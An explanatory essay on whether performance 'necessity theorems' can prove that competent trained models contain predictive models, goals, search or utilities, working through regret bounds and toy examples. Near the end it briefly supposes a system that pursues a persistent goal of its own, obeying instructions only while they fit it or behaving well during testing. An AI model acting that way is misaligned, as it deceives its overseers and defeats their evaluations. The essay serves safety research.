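# Whether performance theorems could show that trained models contain goals, search or utilities

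## The question and the terms it needs

A necessity theorem is a mathematical result that every system that performs well enough on certain tasks has a certain internal feature. In 2025 and 2026 researchers proved several such theorems about predictive models, showing that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must carry information about how its environment responds to its actions. The proofs do not establish that such a system has a goal, searches for ways to reach it, or maximises some quantity, which are the features people usually have in mind when they call a system an agent. Whether similar theorems could cover those features, for systems that perform well but not perfectly, is an open question in AI safety. The question matters because developers train modern models instead of designing them part by part, and they can measure how well a model performs far more easily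 than they can work out what happens inside it.

### Policy and mechanism

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One program plays by planning. For each legal move, it computes the pile that would remain, then every reply open to the opponent, then its own replies to those, until the pile is empty. It picks a move from which it can force a win, or takes one counter if there is no such move. A second program looks up its move in a table with one row for each size of pile. For example, the table says to take two counters from a pile of ten, one from nine and three from seven. If the programmer filled in the table correctly, the two programs make the same move in every position, so an opponent couldn't tell them apart by their moves.

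A system's *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does. Its *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces the policy. The two programs have the same policy but different mechanisms, and a claim about *structure* is a claim about the mechanism. *Behavior versus structure*, an explainer from Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, gives the smaller examples that x + x and 2x are different calculations with the same answer, and that quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Unlimited other mechanisms could produce the same policy. For example, a third program for the counter game could divide the number of counters in the pile by four and take as many counters as the remainder, or one if the remainder is zero. It would play the same moves without planning or storing a table.

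When a game requires a longer memory, the table needs a row for every sequence of observations, not just for every position. Pollett (2022), in lecture notes for an artificial intelligence course at San José State University, describes this "table-driven agent" and says the key challenge of AI is to get rational behaviour from a smallish program instead of a vast table. With ten possible observations per step, twenty steps require 10^20 rows. Nobody would build such a table, but it is still a problem for a proposed theorem, because any argument that starts from the policy alone applies to the table as much as to the planner.

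The three programs behave differently when the game changes. With eleven counters, the planner and the remainder program both correctly take three, but the table has no row for eleven. If the rule is reversed so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the planner needs only one edit, to its test for a win, and it then correctly takes one from ten counters. The table and the remainder program still take two, so a good opponent beats them.

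People who test AI systems for safety are like someone who has only watched the ten-counter game, because agent-like behaviour on the inputs they tried need not carry over to others. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like structure does imply agent-like behaviour more generally, but this is a little too strong, since a planner with a false picture of the rules can play terribly. Success on new inputs is also not in itself a sign of an agent inside, since the remainder program handles a pile of a million counters without planning. Knowledge of the mechanism does support predictions about which changes will break the behaviour.

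In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood (2025) agreed with a reader that the difference between two programs doesn't matter if their outputs match on every conceivable input. But Harwood pointed out that a language model can receive more different sentences than it has room to store. A lookup table of the same size must therefore get some of them wrong, even if nobody has yet found which.

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* adds that either answer would be useful. If agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, measuring performance is enough to bound how agentic a system is. If it does not, there can be reliable, high-performing systems that lack that structure, and Dovetail considers these less dangerous. That last claim needs qualifying, because a lookup table copied move for move from a dangerous planner is just as dangerous on every input it covers.

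### Competence, regret and goals as inputs

"Performs well enough" needs a number. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use the example of a maintenance robot whose task is either to repair a faulty machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose an attempted repair works 60% of the time, a trip to find the engineer works 80% of the time, and there is time for only one of them. The best achievable chance of success is then 0.8. A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds with probability 0.6, a quarter less than the best. That fraction is its *regret*:

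regret = 1 − (achieved chance ÷ best achievable chance) = 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25.

A robot that looks for the engineer three times out of four and otherwise attempts the repair succeeds with probability 0.75, which gives it a regret of about 0.06. Regret compares a system's success rate with the best achievable rate, not with 100%. If the best any robot could manage were 5%, a robot that succeeded 5% of the time would have zero regret.

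*Competence* means regret below a stated level on a stated set of tasks. The limit can apply to each task or to the average across tasks. With a limit of 0.2, a robot that has regret 0 on one task and 0.25 on another fails if the limit applies to each task but passes if it applies to the average, which is 0.125. Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for agents that meet the limit on every goal up to a given complexity. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to meet it only on average. The average is the more realistic condition for trained systems, which can be very good at most tasks in a set and very bad at a few.

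In both works the system is a *goal-conditioned agent*, meaning that its policy takes as input both the goal and what the system has observed. If the robot is given the goal of recharging its battery, it should head for the charger instead of the machine. Calling the system an agent here doesn't imply anything about its mechanism. Even the counter-game table becomes goal-conditioned if it is given a second column of moves for the goal of *not* taking the last counter.

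### Where the question came from

On 23 August 2019, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. His question is the oldest entry that the online forum LessWrong lists under *Agent-Structure Problem*. Garrabrant thought the question was badly specified. He suggested that a better one might be whether anyone can define the vague terms so that the implication is true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he guessed that the answer was mostly no. Making the implication true is easy if it doesn't also have to be useful. If we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the implication holds by definition and is uninformative.

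Garrabrant did not accept the giant table as an immediate counterexample, because somebody has to fill it in. The obvious way to fill in the ten rows of the counter game is to run the planner. So he offered a longer conjecture, that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to one's attention. One reply raised the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp might be an agent, or it might be only part of one, with the searching done by evolution among its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution.

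The longer conjecture is easier to defend, but for trained models it loses most of what made the question interesting. Training is itself an optimisation process, so "there was a search somewhere in the history" is true of every trained model, including any that contain no search. For safety, the question has to be about the model itself.

Two years later, John Wentworth turned the question into a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He asks what "type signature" an agent has, borrowing a term from programming, where a type specifies what kind of data a function takes in and returns. An answer has to cover *representation* (the high-level components and the data structure of each), *interfaces* (what passes between the components, and between them and the environment) and *embedding* (how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical or computational system).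 A selection theorem is any result about which type signatures a pressure such as natural selection, market competition or machine-learning training will favour across a broad class of environments.

Wentworth's worked example is the best-known family of selection theorems, the coherence theorems. They show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The representation is a utility function plus a probability distribution, and the interfaces are bets coming in and actions going out. The embedding is "behavioral equivalence", which means that the system acts *as if* it had these components. The theorems do not establish whether anything inside the system corresponds to those components.

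The programme is deliberately broad about what counts as a selection theorem. Such a theorem might describe every optimum, most optima, or only those that a particular process tends to find, and it might settle only a small part of the type signature. Necessity theorems are the strict case, in which *every* system that meets the performance condition has the feature. Nayebi proves necessity theorems and presents them as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense.

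In 2022 Thomas Kwa wrote down the theorem that Wentworth's work was aiming at and offered $5,000, declining to zero over about a year, to anyone who could state it precisely and prove it before Wentworth did. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) reproduces Kwa's version. Under the proposed theorem, a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches one as the model or the optimisation pressure grows. Kwa added that having these components is a property of the system's structure, not its behaviour.

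Wentworth later noted that the word "robustly" was missing from the requirement that the system steer the world. A reader commenting on the post offered two examples of things that push distant things into a narrow set of states without planning. One was a virus that spreads through a population and leaves everyone coughing, and the other was a script that waits a day and then takes over computers through an undiscovered flaw in Linux. Another reader answered that the script works only until someone patches the flaw, and the virus only until people become immune or develop a vaccine, whereas a system that could model and plan would find another way in. A robustness condition would rule out both examples, but it does not obviously rule out evolution, which keeps adapting. The second reader admitted to being most confused about that case.

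Altair (2024) continued the work in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which divides agent structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. Altair wrote that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

### Whether "agent" is the right category

In a review of *Selection Theorems*, the LessWrong user DragonGod called it the most promising line of work in agent foundations but objected to the word "agent". Coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, that do not depend on how the system reached its present situation, and that rank every pair of options. People do not have such preferences, and neither do financial markets, even though markets are hard to exploit. DragonGod worried that searching for the type signature of *agents* makes a similar mistake by assuming that powerful systems are agents. Base language models,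 which are trained only to predict text, are powerful but do not fit the traditional picture of an agent. One can describe a pocket calculator as an agent too, but the description does not help predict what it will do.

DragonGod proposed to study "artifacts" instead, meaning whatever an optimisation process produces. Examples include brains, trained models, the quicksort algorithm and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of two. The theorems would let researchers infer an artifact's properties from the objective of the process that produced it, and infer which objectives could have produced a given artifact.

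The objection is a good one against theorems that assume agency, but it has less force against necessity theorems that assume only performance. Richens and colleagues impose no rationality conditions. They assume a policy with bounded regret, whatever mechanism produces it. Their theorem therefore covers a base language model only if the model reliably achieves the goals written into its prompt, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the model is an agent. The objection still applies to a theorem's conclusion. If "has a goal" or "searches" turns out to be a poor description of what training produces, a theorem with that conclusion will be false or true only of a narrow class of systems.

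### Four features a system might have

Kwa's conclusion and Altair's picture both combine several features, and the proofs so far have established only one of them. The planner in the counter game has all four features, each in an identifiable place.

Its *predictive model* is the part that computes that taking two counters from ten leaves eight, and what the opponent can do next. Richens and colleagues and Nayebi have shown that this part is necessary. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends the argument to what an agent's memory must contain when its input doesn't include the relevant facts.

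A *goal representation* is an internal variable that stands for an outcome and causes the system to choose actions that lead to it. In the counter-game program, it is the line of code that marks taking the last counter as the outcome to bring about. A thermostat's set point comes close to being a goal representation, even though the thermostat does no planning. A weather simulation has no goal representation, although it predicts a great deal.

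*Search* is a part of the mechanism that uses the predictive model to turn a problem or goal into a plan. The procedure that runs through moves and replies until it finds a winning line is an example, and the remainder program wins the same games without search.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, and the system maximises their expected value. In the counter game it could be one for a win and zero for a loss, which adds nothing to the goal. It does add something when outcomes vary by degree and the system has to choose between a safe, modest result and a risky, better one. The term is also ambiguous in a way that the other three mostly are not. A system may store such numbers and calculate with them, or it may only behave as if it did, which is a fact about its policy. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even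 to a policy that picks actions at random.

Proving that a system has a predictive model does not prove that it searches or that it stores goals or utilities. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They recover the model from the agent's choices alone, so the result holds for a sufficiently large goal-conditioned table as well as for a planner. A theorem about search, or about stored goals and utilities, would have to infer the mechanism from the policy, which the predictive-model proofs did not need to do.

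## Competent agents encode a predictive model

The idea that good control requires a model is much older than the recent proofs. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that holds a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues point out that, even with several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby showed only that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted that policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. The theorem therefore doesn't show that good regulators need predictive models, although its title suggests that it does.

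A constant policy also assigns an action to each state. If a greenhouse holds its temperature whenever the vents are open, whatever the weather, then a controller that always outputs "open" is a perfect regulator, but its output carries no information about the weather. Nayebi links this flaw to the choice of task, since constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires coordination over many steps. To avoid the flaw, a theorem needs tasks in which the right choice depends on how the environment behaves. For the agent's choices to reveal actual probabilities, the right choice must also change at a point that depends on those probabilities.

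### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues built their theorem around tasks of this kind. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent always sees the current state, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. They recover the environment's *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. In a building with a sticking door, for example, one of these might be the chance P = 0.3 that a push opens the door. Anyone with the full list can simulate the environment under any policy, so a list of estimates with bounded error counts as a predictive model.

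Goals are built from simple conditions, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of conditions in a fixed order, and the number of conditions in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or". Given a goal, the agent chooses its actions deterministically and may use everything it has seen so far. Its regret must be at most d on every goal of depth n or less.

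The proof uses one family of these goals. For example, a robot in the building might be told either to press the red button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most r times, or to press the blue button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than r times. Its first action commits it to one alternative. After that, all it can usefully do is keep returning to the door and pushing, which is always possible because every state is reachable and the goal has no deadline. The rest of the building therefore doesn't affect its best chance of success. After pressing red, that chance is the probability that a door that opens on 30% of pushes will open at most r times in 50. After pressing blue, it is one minus that probability.

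With r = 10, red succeeds 8% of the time and blue 92%. With r = 14 the chances are 45% and 55%, and with r = 15 they are 57% and 43%. A perfect robot therefore presses blue for every r up to 14 and red from 15 onwards. Someone who sees only the goals and the first button presses can find this switching point, 15, and divide it by 50 to get 0.3. In general the switching point is the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities.

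An imperfect robot can press the wrong button, but only when the two chances are close enough. If its regret is at most d, the branch it picks must have at least 1 − d times the chance of the better one. With d = 0.1 this leaves no slack at all in the example, and the robot still has to switch at 15. With d = 0.9 it can go wrong for any r from 11 to 18, so the switching point can fall anywhere from 11 to 19, and the estimate of P anywhere from 0.22 to 0.38. The theorem's general bound is

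error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

Each try uses two conditions and the button press uses one more, so 50 tries correspond to a depth of n = 101. For P = 0.3, the bound is then about 0.07 at d = 0.1 and 0.20 at d = 0.9. These bounds are looser than the ranges in the example because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution and is therefore much looser than necessary for any particular one.

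For any d below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. At d = 0.9 and a depth of 10,001, it is about 0.02. So even an agent whose chance of success falls 90% short of the best achievable must encode an accurate model, provided it never does worse than that on very deep goals. The theorem covers any mechanism, so it bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that intelligent behaviour can come from direct interaction with the world, which is "its own best model". Developers can still train an agent without giving it an explicit model, but if the agent succeeds at deep enough goals, its policy will contain a model anyway.

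The error bound is less informative for rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.001, n = 101 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an imperfect agent need not have learned about unlikely transitions at all. This is a problem for extracting the model for safety purposes, since accidents are often unlikely transitions.

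### Short-sighted agents and the experiment

At a depth of n = 1, the bound's denominator is zero, so the bound gives no information. This could mean that short-sighted agents need no model, or that the proof fails to detect the model they have. Richens and colleagues settled the matter with a second theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even a policy that is optimal on every such goal gives no bound on any individual transition probability.

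This is because a myopic robot needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, it should push, whether the chances are 30% and 10% or 90% and 80%. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the robot's choices give no information about the probabilities. In general, an optimal robot's choice does give some information, since if it pushes, pushing must work at least as well as pulling.

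The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, then applied the procedure to each agent and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The procedure worked even though every agent violated the theorem's central assumption by having a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning that it failed completely where success was possible. Better-trained agents could handle deeper goals with a low average regret, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth an agent could handle.

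This is encouraging, with two qualifications. First, the improvement appeared when comparing better-trained agents with worse-trained ones. For any one agent, deeper questions soon stopped helping. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at a depth of 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 from 200 onwards, presumably because questions can't extract more than the agent has learned. Second, and more important for the claim that competent agents must have a model, these agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit list of transition probabilities and planned with it. The extraction procedure never looked at that list, so recovering it was a fair test of the procedure, but the experiment does not test whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

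### Randomised choices and average regret

The robot in the example never randomises, but many trained agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their regret is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that chooses between red and blue by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. The best chance is at most 1, so its regret never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door. With a lower regret limit, the robot has to favour the better button whenever the gap between the two chances is wide enough, and the point where its preference switches brackets P as before. The formula gives a looser bound, 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.3, 50 tries and d = 0.1.

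Nayebi also allows randomising, and drops the requirement that the agent do tolerably well on every goal. The method treats each either-or goal as a bet. If w is the probability that the agent picks the worse branch and m is the margin, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

At a margin of 0.25, the better branch succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so a robot that picks the worse branch 15% of the time has a regret of 0.1. At a margin of 0.01, a robot that always picks the worse branch has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent picks the worse branch when the margin is large, but hardly limits it when the margin is close to zero.

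Theorem 1 applies this to the same family of goals. Here n is the number of tries, not the depth. Nayebi lets r run from 0 to n and adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than r", which for a perfect agent gives the switching point. Bets near the switching point have small margins, so the agent may get them wrong, but the number of such bets grows only in proportion to √n. Everywhere else the margins are large and low average regret limits the mistakes. The average error in the recovered probabilities is therefore at most

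t/√n + d/c + a term of order 1/n,

where d is now the *average* regret. The other two quantities depend on g, the margin at which the proof separates clear bets from unclear ones: t = √((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)) and c = 4g/(1 + 2g). With g = 0.25, d = 0.05 and n = 400, the first two terms are 0.087 and 0.075.

More tries shrink the 0.087 but not the 0.075. A larger g brings the second term down towards 0.05, the average regret, but never below it, and makes the first term larger. A better proof could not remove this floor. Suppose a robot switches too late for every transition, so that it bets wrongly on 5% of the values of r. When n is large, nearly all of those bets have a clear answer, so its regret is close to 1 on 5% of the goals and close to 0 on the rest. Its average regret is about 0.05, and the estimate of P is wrong by 0.05 however large n becomes. The original theorem excludes such a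 robot because it fails almost completely on some goals. A limit on average regret therefore cannot guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model.

### How much causal knowledge the model contains

The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes an action, which makes them a kind of causal information. Nayebi shows that they do not determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose a hidden coin toss turns a lamp on or off in each of two rooms. In the first room, a switch has no effect on the lamp. In the second, pressing the switch reverses the result of the coin toss. The lamp comes on half the time in both rooms, whether or not anyone presses the switch, so an agent that knows every transition probability cannot tell which room it is in. But if the lamp came on when nobody pressed the switch, pressing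 it would have left the lamp on in the first room and off in the second.

An earlier necessity theorem concerns a different kind of causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which adapts to a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a state records whether a lamp is on and whether the room is bright. A robot that knows the transition probabilities can predict which actions lead to which combinations, and that is enough for it to achieve any goal it receives. But it can't tell from those probabilities whether the lamp lights the room or a bright room triggers the lamp, which it would need to know if somebody covered the lamp with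 a cloth.

### Hidden states and memory

Real agents rarely observe everything that matters. A robot's camera might show a closed door but not whether it is bolted from the other side. The robot's chance of getting through then depends on how likely each hidden state is, and different hidden states can produce the same observations. Low regret is therefore no longer enough to recover the transition probabilities without further assumptions.

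Nayebi responds by changing what the agent has to predict. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, such as "push twice, then see the corridor". The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, and the environment then carries out the actions. By Theorem 2, an agent with low average regret puts little probability on the wrong bet when the answer is clear. If the average regret is 0.05 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent's average probability of betting wrongly on those tests is at most 0.15. The tests must include a fair share where "yes" is clearly right and a fair share where "no" is. Otherwise an agent could do well by always betting "yes", and the result would have the same flaw as the good regulator theorem.

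This is a weak kind of predictive model because it shows only whether each probability is above or below one half. The best bet is the same for a 60% event as for a 90% event. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets on every test need not reveal the probabilities. Theorem 3 therefore uses *threshold bets*, in which the agent chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Given tickets with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent prefers a 70% event to the seven worst tickets, and seven out of ten gives the estimate 0.7. For K tickets and an average regret of d, the average squared error is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and d = 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

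Testers can use threshold bets to recover predictions one test at a time. Theorem 4 shows that they can also recover the rule for updating predictions after each action and observation, as long as a finite set of tests captures the whole situation and the rule is linear. Nayebi expects these conditions to hold only in restricted settings that testers can reset. Theorem 3 doesn't require them, so testers could in principle apply it to advanced agents in open-ended settings.

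Theorem 5 gives a condition under which an agent's memory must distinguish two histories. For example, a robot might reach the same junction after passing a sign that showed the charger on the left or one that showed it on the right. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to place the same bet on "turn left, then see the charger", and that bet will be bad for at least one of them. When the right bets are opposite and the margin is 0.25 or more, the average regret over both is at least one third, so an agent with lower regret must have different memory states after the two histories. Under further assumptions about the tasks, Nayebi derives corollaries about modular memory, tracking the current task regime, and different agents converging on the same memory.

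Of these results, the memory theorem comes closest to a claim about mechanism, because it constrains the internal state through which the history affects the agent's choices. But it constrains only which histories that state must distinguish, and a lookup table that stores every history separately meets this constraint because it distinguishes all of them.

Cifuentes handles hidden states differently, by stating the goals in terms of the true states even though the agent cannot see them. Transition probabilities can then still be recovered, as in the original result, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the agent's only real decision is whether to pick the red or blue button, and it must know P to pick the right one. After that it can move at random, because there is no deadline and random movement eventually brings it back to the door as often as it needs.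 The agent may achieve its goal without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and may fail if slow success counts for less. The theorem for hidden states therefore holds partly because its goals are unusual.

### Narrower forms of competence

The original theorem is stated for agents that do reasonably well on *every* goal up to a certain depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent cannot keep this up as goals get deeper if its policy is deterministic, not optimal, and dependent only on the goal and the current state. For any regret limit below 1, such an agent will exceed the limit on some deep enough goal. Small faults compound over repeated steps. For example, if a robot does one step only 95% as well as possible, and a goal requires that step to succeed 100 times in a row, its chance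 of success is less than 1% of the best achievable.

The impossibility result leaves the original theorem standing. An agent that can use its whole history falls outside it, and the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only about n either-or goals for each transition, not every goal. But it does suggest that the useful question is which parts of an environment an agent has modelled. Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If the agent's regret is at most d on goals that isolate that transition, the error in its estimate is at most

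1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + P(1 − P) × d / (1 − 2d).

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and d = 0.1, this is about 0.03, and most of it does not shrink as n grows. The procedure for certifying a transition takes the true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check an agent in a simulator whose probabilities they already know, but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) restrict the actions instead. An *affordance* is an action that will have its intended result in the current state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm beside the block, but not for one across the room. They prove that an agent that is competent at tasks built from its affordances encodes a *partial* model, which covers only those actions. The typical error again falls in proportion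 to 1/√n. The agent may fail badly on some tasks, but the theorem assumes that failing one task doesn't make failing another more likely. Trained systems probably violate that assumption, because a single misunderstanding can cause failures on many similar tasks.

The number of goals can also be reduced. Cifuentes shows that, for deterministic agents, comparing one run of successes with one run of failures is enough. Suppose a perfect robot prefers the goal "the door fails to open three times in a row" to "the door opens once", which it prefers in turn to "the door fails to open four times in a row". Those two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. But long runs almost never happen. At n = 50 and P = 0.3, even the best possible agent would achieve the most informative goals only about once in fifty million attempts,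 so no one could measure an agent's regret on them by watching it try. In the original either-or goals, by contrast, the better branch always succeeds at least half the time.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, go furthest in this direction, requiring competence at only one task. Their agent maximises one reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and its action depends only on the current state. Before seeing the policy, an observer considers every possible environment equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. There are mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy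 is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy carries about 46 bits of information about the environment, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 probabilities. "Information about the environment" can mean very little here. An optimal policy that takes the same action in every state carries as many bits as any other, because learning that one action is best everywhere rules out all but a tiny share of environments. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model must take, and they leave open how much information a *nearly* optimal policy carries. These proofs therefore yield a usable predictive model only if the agent is competent at many goals whose right answers change at different points, not just at one task.

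### Encoding a model and using one

These theorems all concern what someone could work out from an agent's choices. Suppose an engineer measures the sticking door, finds that it opens 30% of the time, and lists which button to press for each r from 0 to 50, with blue up to 14 and red from 15 onwards. The engineer then gives the robot only the list. Anyone who has the list can recover the probability by counting the 15 blue entries and dividing by 50, but the robot just looks up an entry and presses a button, without ever predicting whether the door will open.

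Richens and colleagues set this limit on their own theorem. In a neural network the policy is a function of the internal activations, so the information must be somewhere in those activations. The theorem does not identify where it is, what form it takes or whether any later computation depends on it. The model can also leave out some of what an agent knows. An agent with an accurate model and a faulty planner may choose so badly that its regret is high, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

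A variant of the result recovers the agent's own beliefs instead of the true probabilities. It measures the agent's regret against what the agent expects to happen, so if a robot is wrong about the door, the variant recovers the robot's mistaken probability. But it assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which a theorem showing that agents must use a model would need to prove.

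Showing that a system *can* support planning is much easier. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and used the predictions in a search program. With three blocks, a search limited to actions the model proposed as feasible needed an average of 2.75 simulations to find a rewarding arrangement, while a search over all actions found none in four simulations. The model's predictions were evidently good enough to plan with. But the researchers wrote the search program and ran it outside the model, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model plans with these predictions when it acts by itself.

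The goal is an input to these proofs, not a conclusion. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two other problems. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from the environment and the agent's policy. Their theorem derives the environment from the policy and the goal. The tester writes the goal, gives it to the agent, and has to know it to interpret the agent's choice. Pressing the blue button reveals something about the door only to someone who knows what the robot was told to do. A robot that follows every instruction because obedience serves some further aim of its own would satisfy the theorem's condition just as well as a robot with no aims at all, and the tester would recover the same model from both.

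## Whether competence forces an internal goal

The predictive-model theorems leave open whether a competent system has a goal of its own. The question is difficult partly because "having a goal" can mean at least four things, and competence bears differently on each.

### Four senses of having a goal

A system has a *given goal* when someone supplies the goal as an input, as the predictive-model theorems assume.

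An *ascribed goal* is a goal that predicts the system's behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour this way the intentional stance. A chess player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants checkmate, without knowing its code. An ascribed goal depends only on the policy, so in the counter game the planner, the remainder program and the table all have the same one.

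A *goal representation* is a variable inside a system that stands for an outcome and steers the system's actions towards that outcome. A thermostat's set point comes close to being one, but only in the right surroundings. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then chills the room, because it responds to a drop in temperature by turning on the device that was supposed to be a heater. The set point has not changed, but the thermostat's actions no longer bring the room to that temperature.

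A *persistent goal* is one that the system keeps across tasks and instructions. For example, a robot might keep its battery charged whatever task it is given, and find another way to the charger if someone blocks the usual one. Safety concerns are mostly about persistent goals, because a system that has one may follow instructions only while they are compatible with that goal. A goal representation need not persist, since the next instruction can overwrite it. A persistent goal also need not be stored in a single identifiable variable.

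### What low regret proves about given goals

Under Nayebi's memory theorem, an agent with low regret must remember the difference between two histories that call for opposite bets. The following argument adapts Nayebi's proof to reach a similar result for goals, replacing the two histories with two goal inputs.

A robot at a junction might be told to go to the charger or to the faulty machine. Turning left gets it to the charger 90% of the time and to the machine 10% of the time, and turning right does the reverse. The instruction affects the robot's choice only through the internal state it produces. If both instructions produce the same state, the robot must turn left with the same probability, q, after either one. It then takes the wrong turn with probability 1 − q when told to go to the charger and with probability q when told to go to the machine. These probabilities add up to 1, so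 averaged over the two instructions, the robot takes the wrong turn half the time.

As in Nayebi's bets, regret here is the probability of choosing wrongly times 4m/(1 + 2m), a factor that grows with the margin m. If the margin is at least g under both goals and the goals are equally common, then

average regret ≥ c(g)/2, where c(g) = 4g/(1 + 2g).

At the junction, g is 0.4, which gives a bound of 0.44. A robot that always turns left has a regret of 0 on one goal and 0.89 on the other, and a robot that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.44 on both. Any robot with an average regret below 0.44 must have different internal states for the two goals.

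Internal states in a trained network are rarely identical, so an approximate version is more useful. If the robot's probability of turning left is higher by D when its goal is the charger, the two chances of a wrong turn add up to 1 − D, and average regret is at least c(g)(1 − D)/2. A robot with average regret of 0.1 at this junction must therefore have D of at least 0.775, so its internal states must differ enough to produce that difference in behaviour.

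The bound weakens quickly when the two goals are a small part of the test. If they make up a tenth of the tasks and the robot is perfect at everything else, confusing them gives it an average regret of only 0.044. A system can therefore have a good average over a broad set of tasks while treating a few goals as the same.

The argument can establish little more than this result, which is weak. Low regret forces the system to have internal states that differ between goals, but that difference was already present in the input. A lookup table with one column per goal meets this requirement, because the column number is an internal state that differs between goals and changes the action. So does a wire that carries the instruction unchanged to the part of the robot that picks a direction.

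The internal state also need not represent an outcome. At the junction, the robot could translate "charger" into "left" as soon as it receives the instruction, and store only "left". Giving the instruction before the robot knows which side it will approach from would rule that out, but the robot could still store "left from the south, right from the north", a short plan that doesn't represent the charger. As starting points are added, the list grows until storing the destination takes less memory, but a longer list does not increase regret.

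The proof doesn't show whether a system has persistent goals, because it compares what happens inside the system under two instructions, and a persistent goal would be the same under both. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things its tasks never test.

If anything, competence is evidence against some persistent goals. Suppose that every choice in a test has a margin of at least 0.4 and the robot's average regret is 0.05. It then chooses wrongly at most about 6% of the time, so a persistent goal can't make it depart from its instructions more often than that. The robot could still have a goal that seldom conflicts with the tested instructions, or one that it serves best by behaving well during testing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues,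 2026) gives the second possibility as a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

### Memory for a hidden regime

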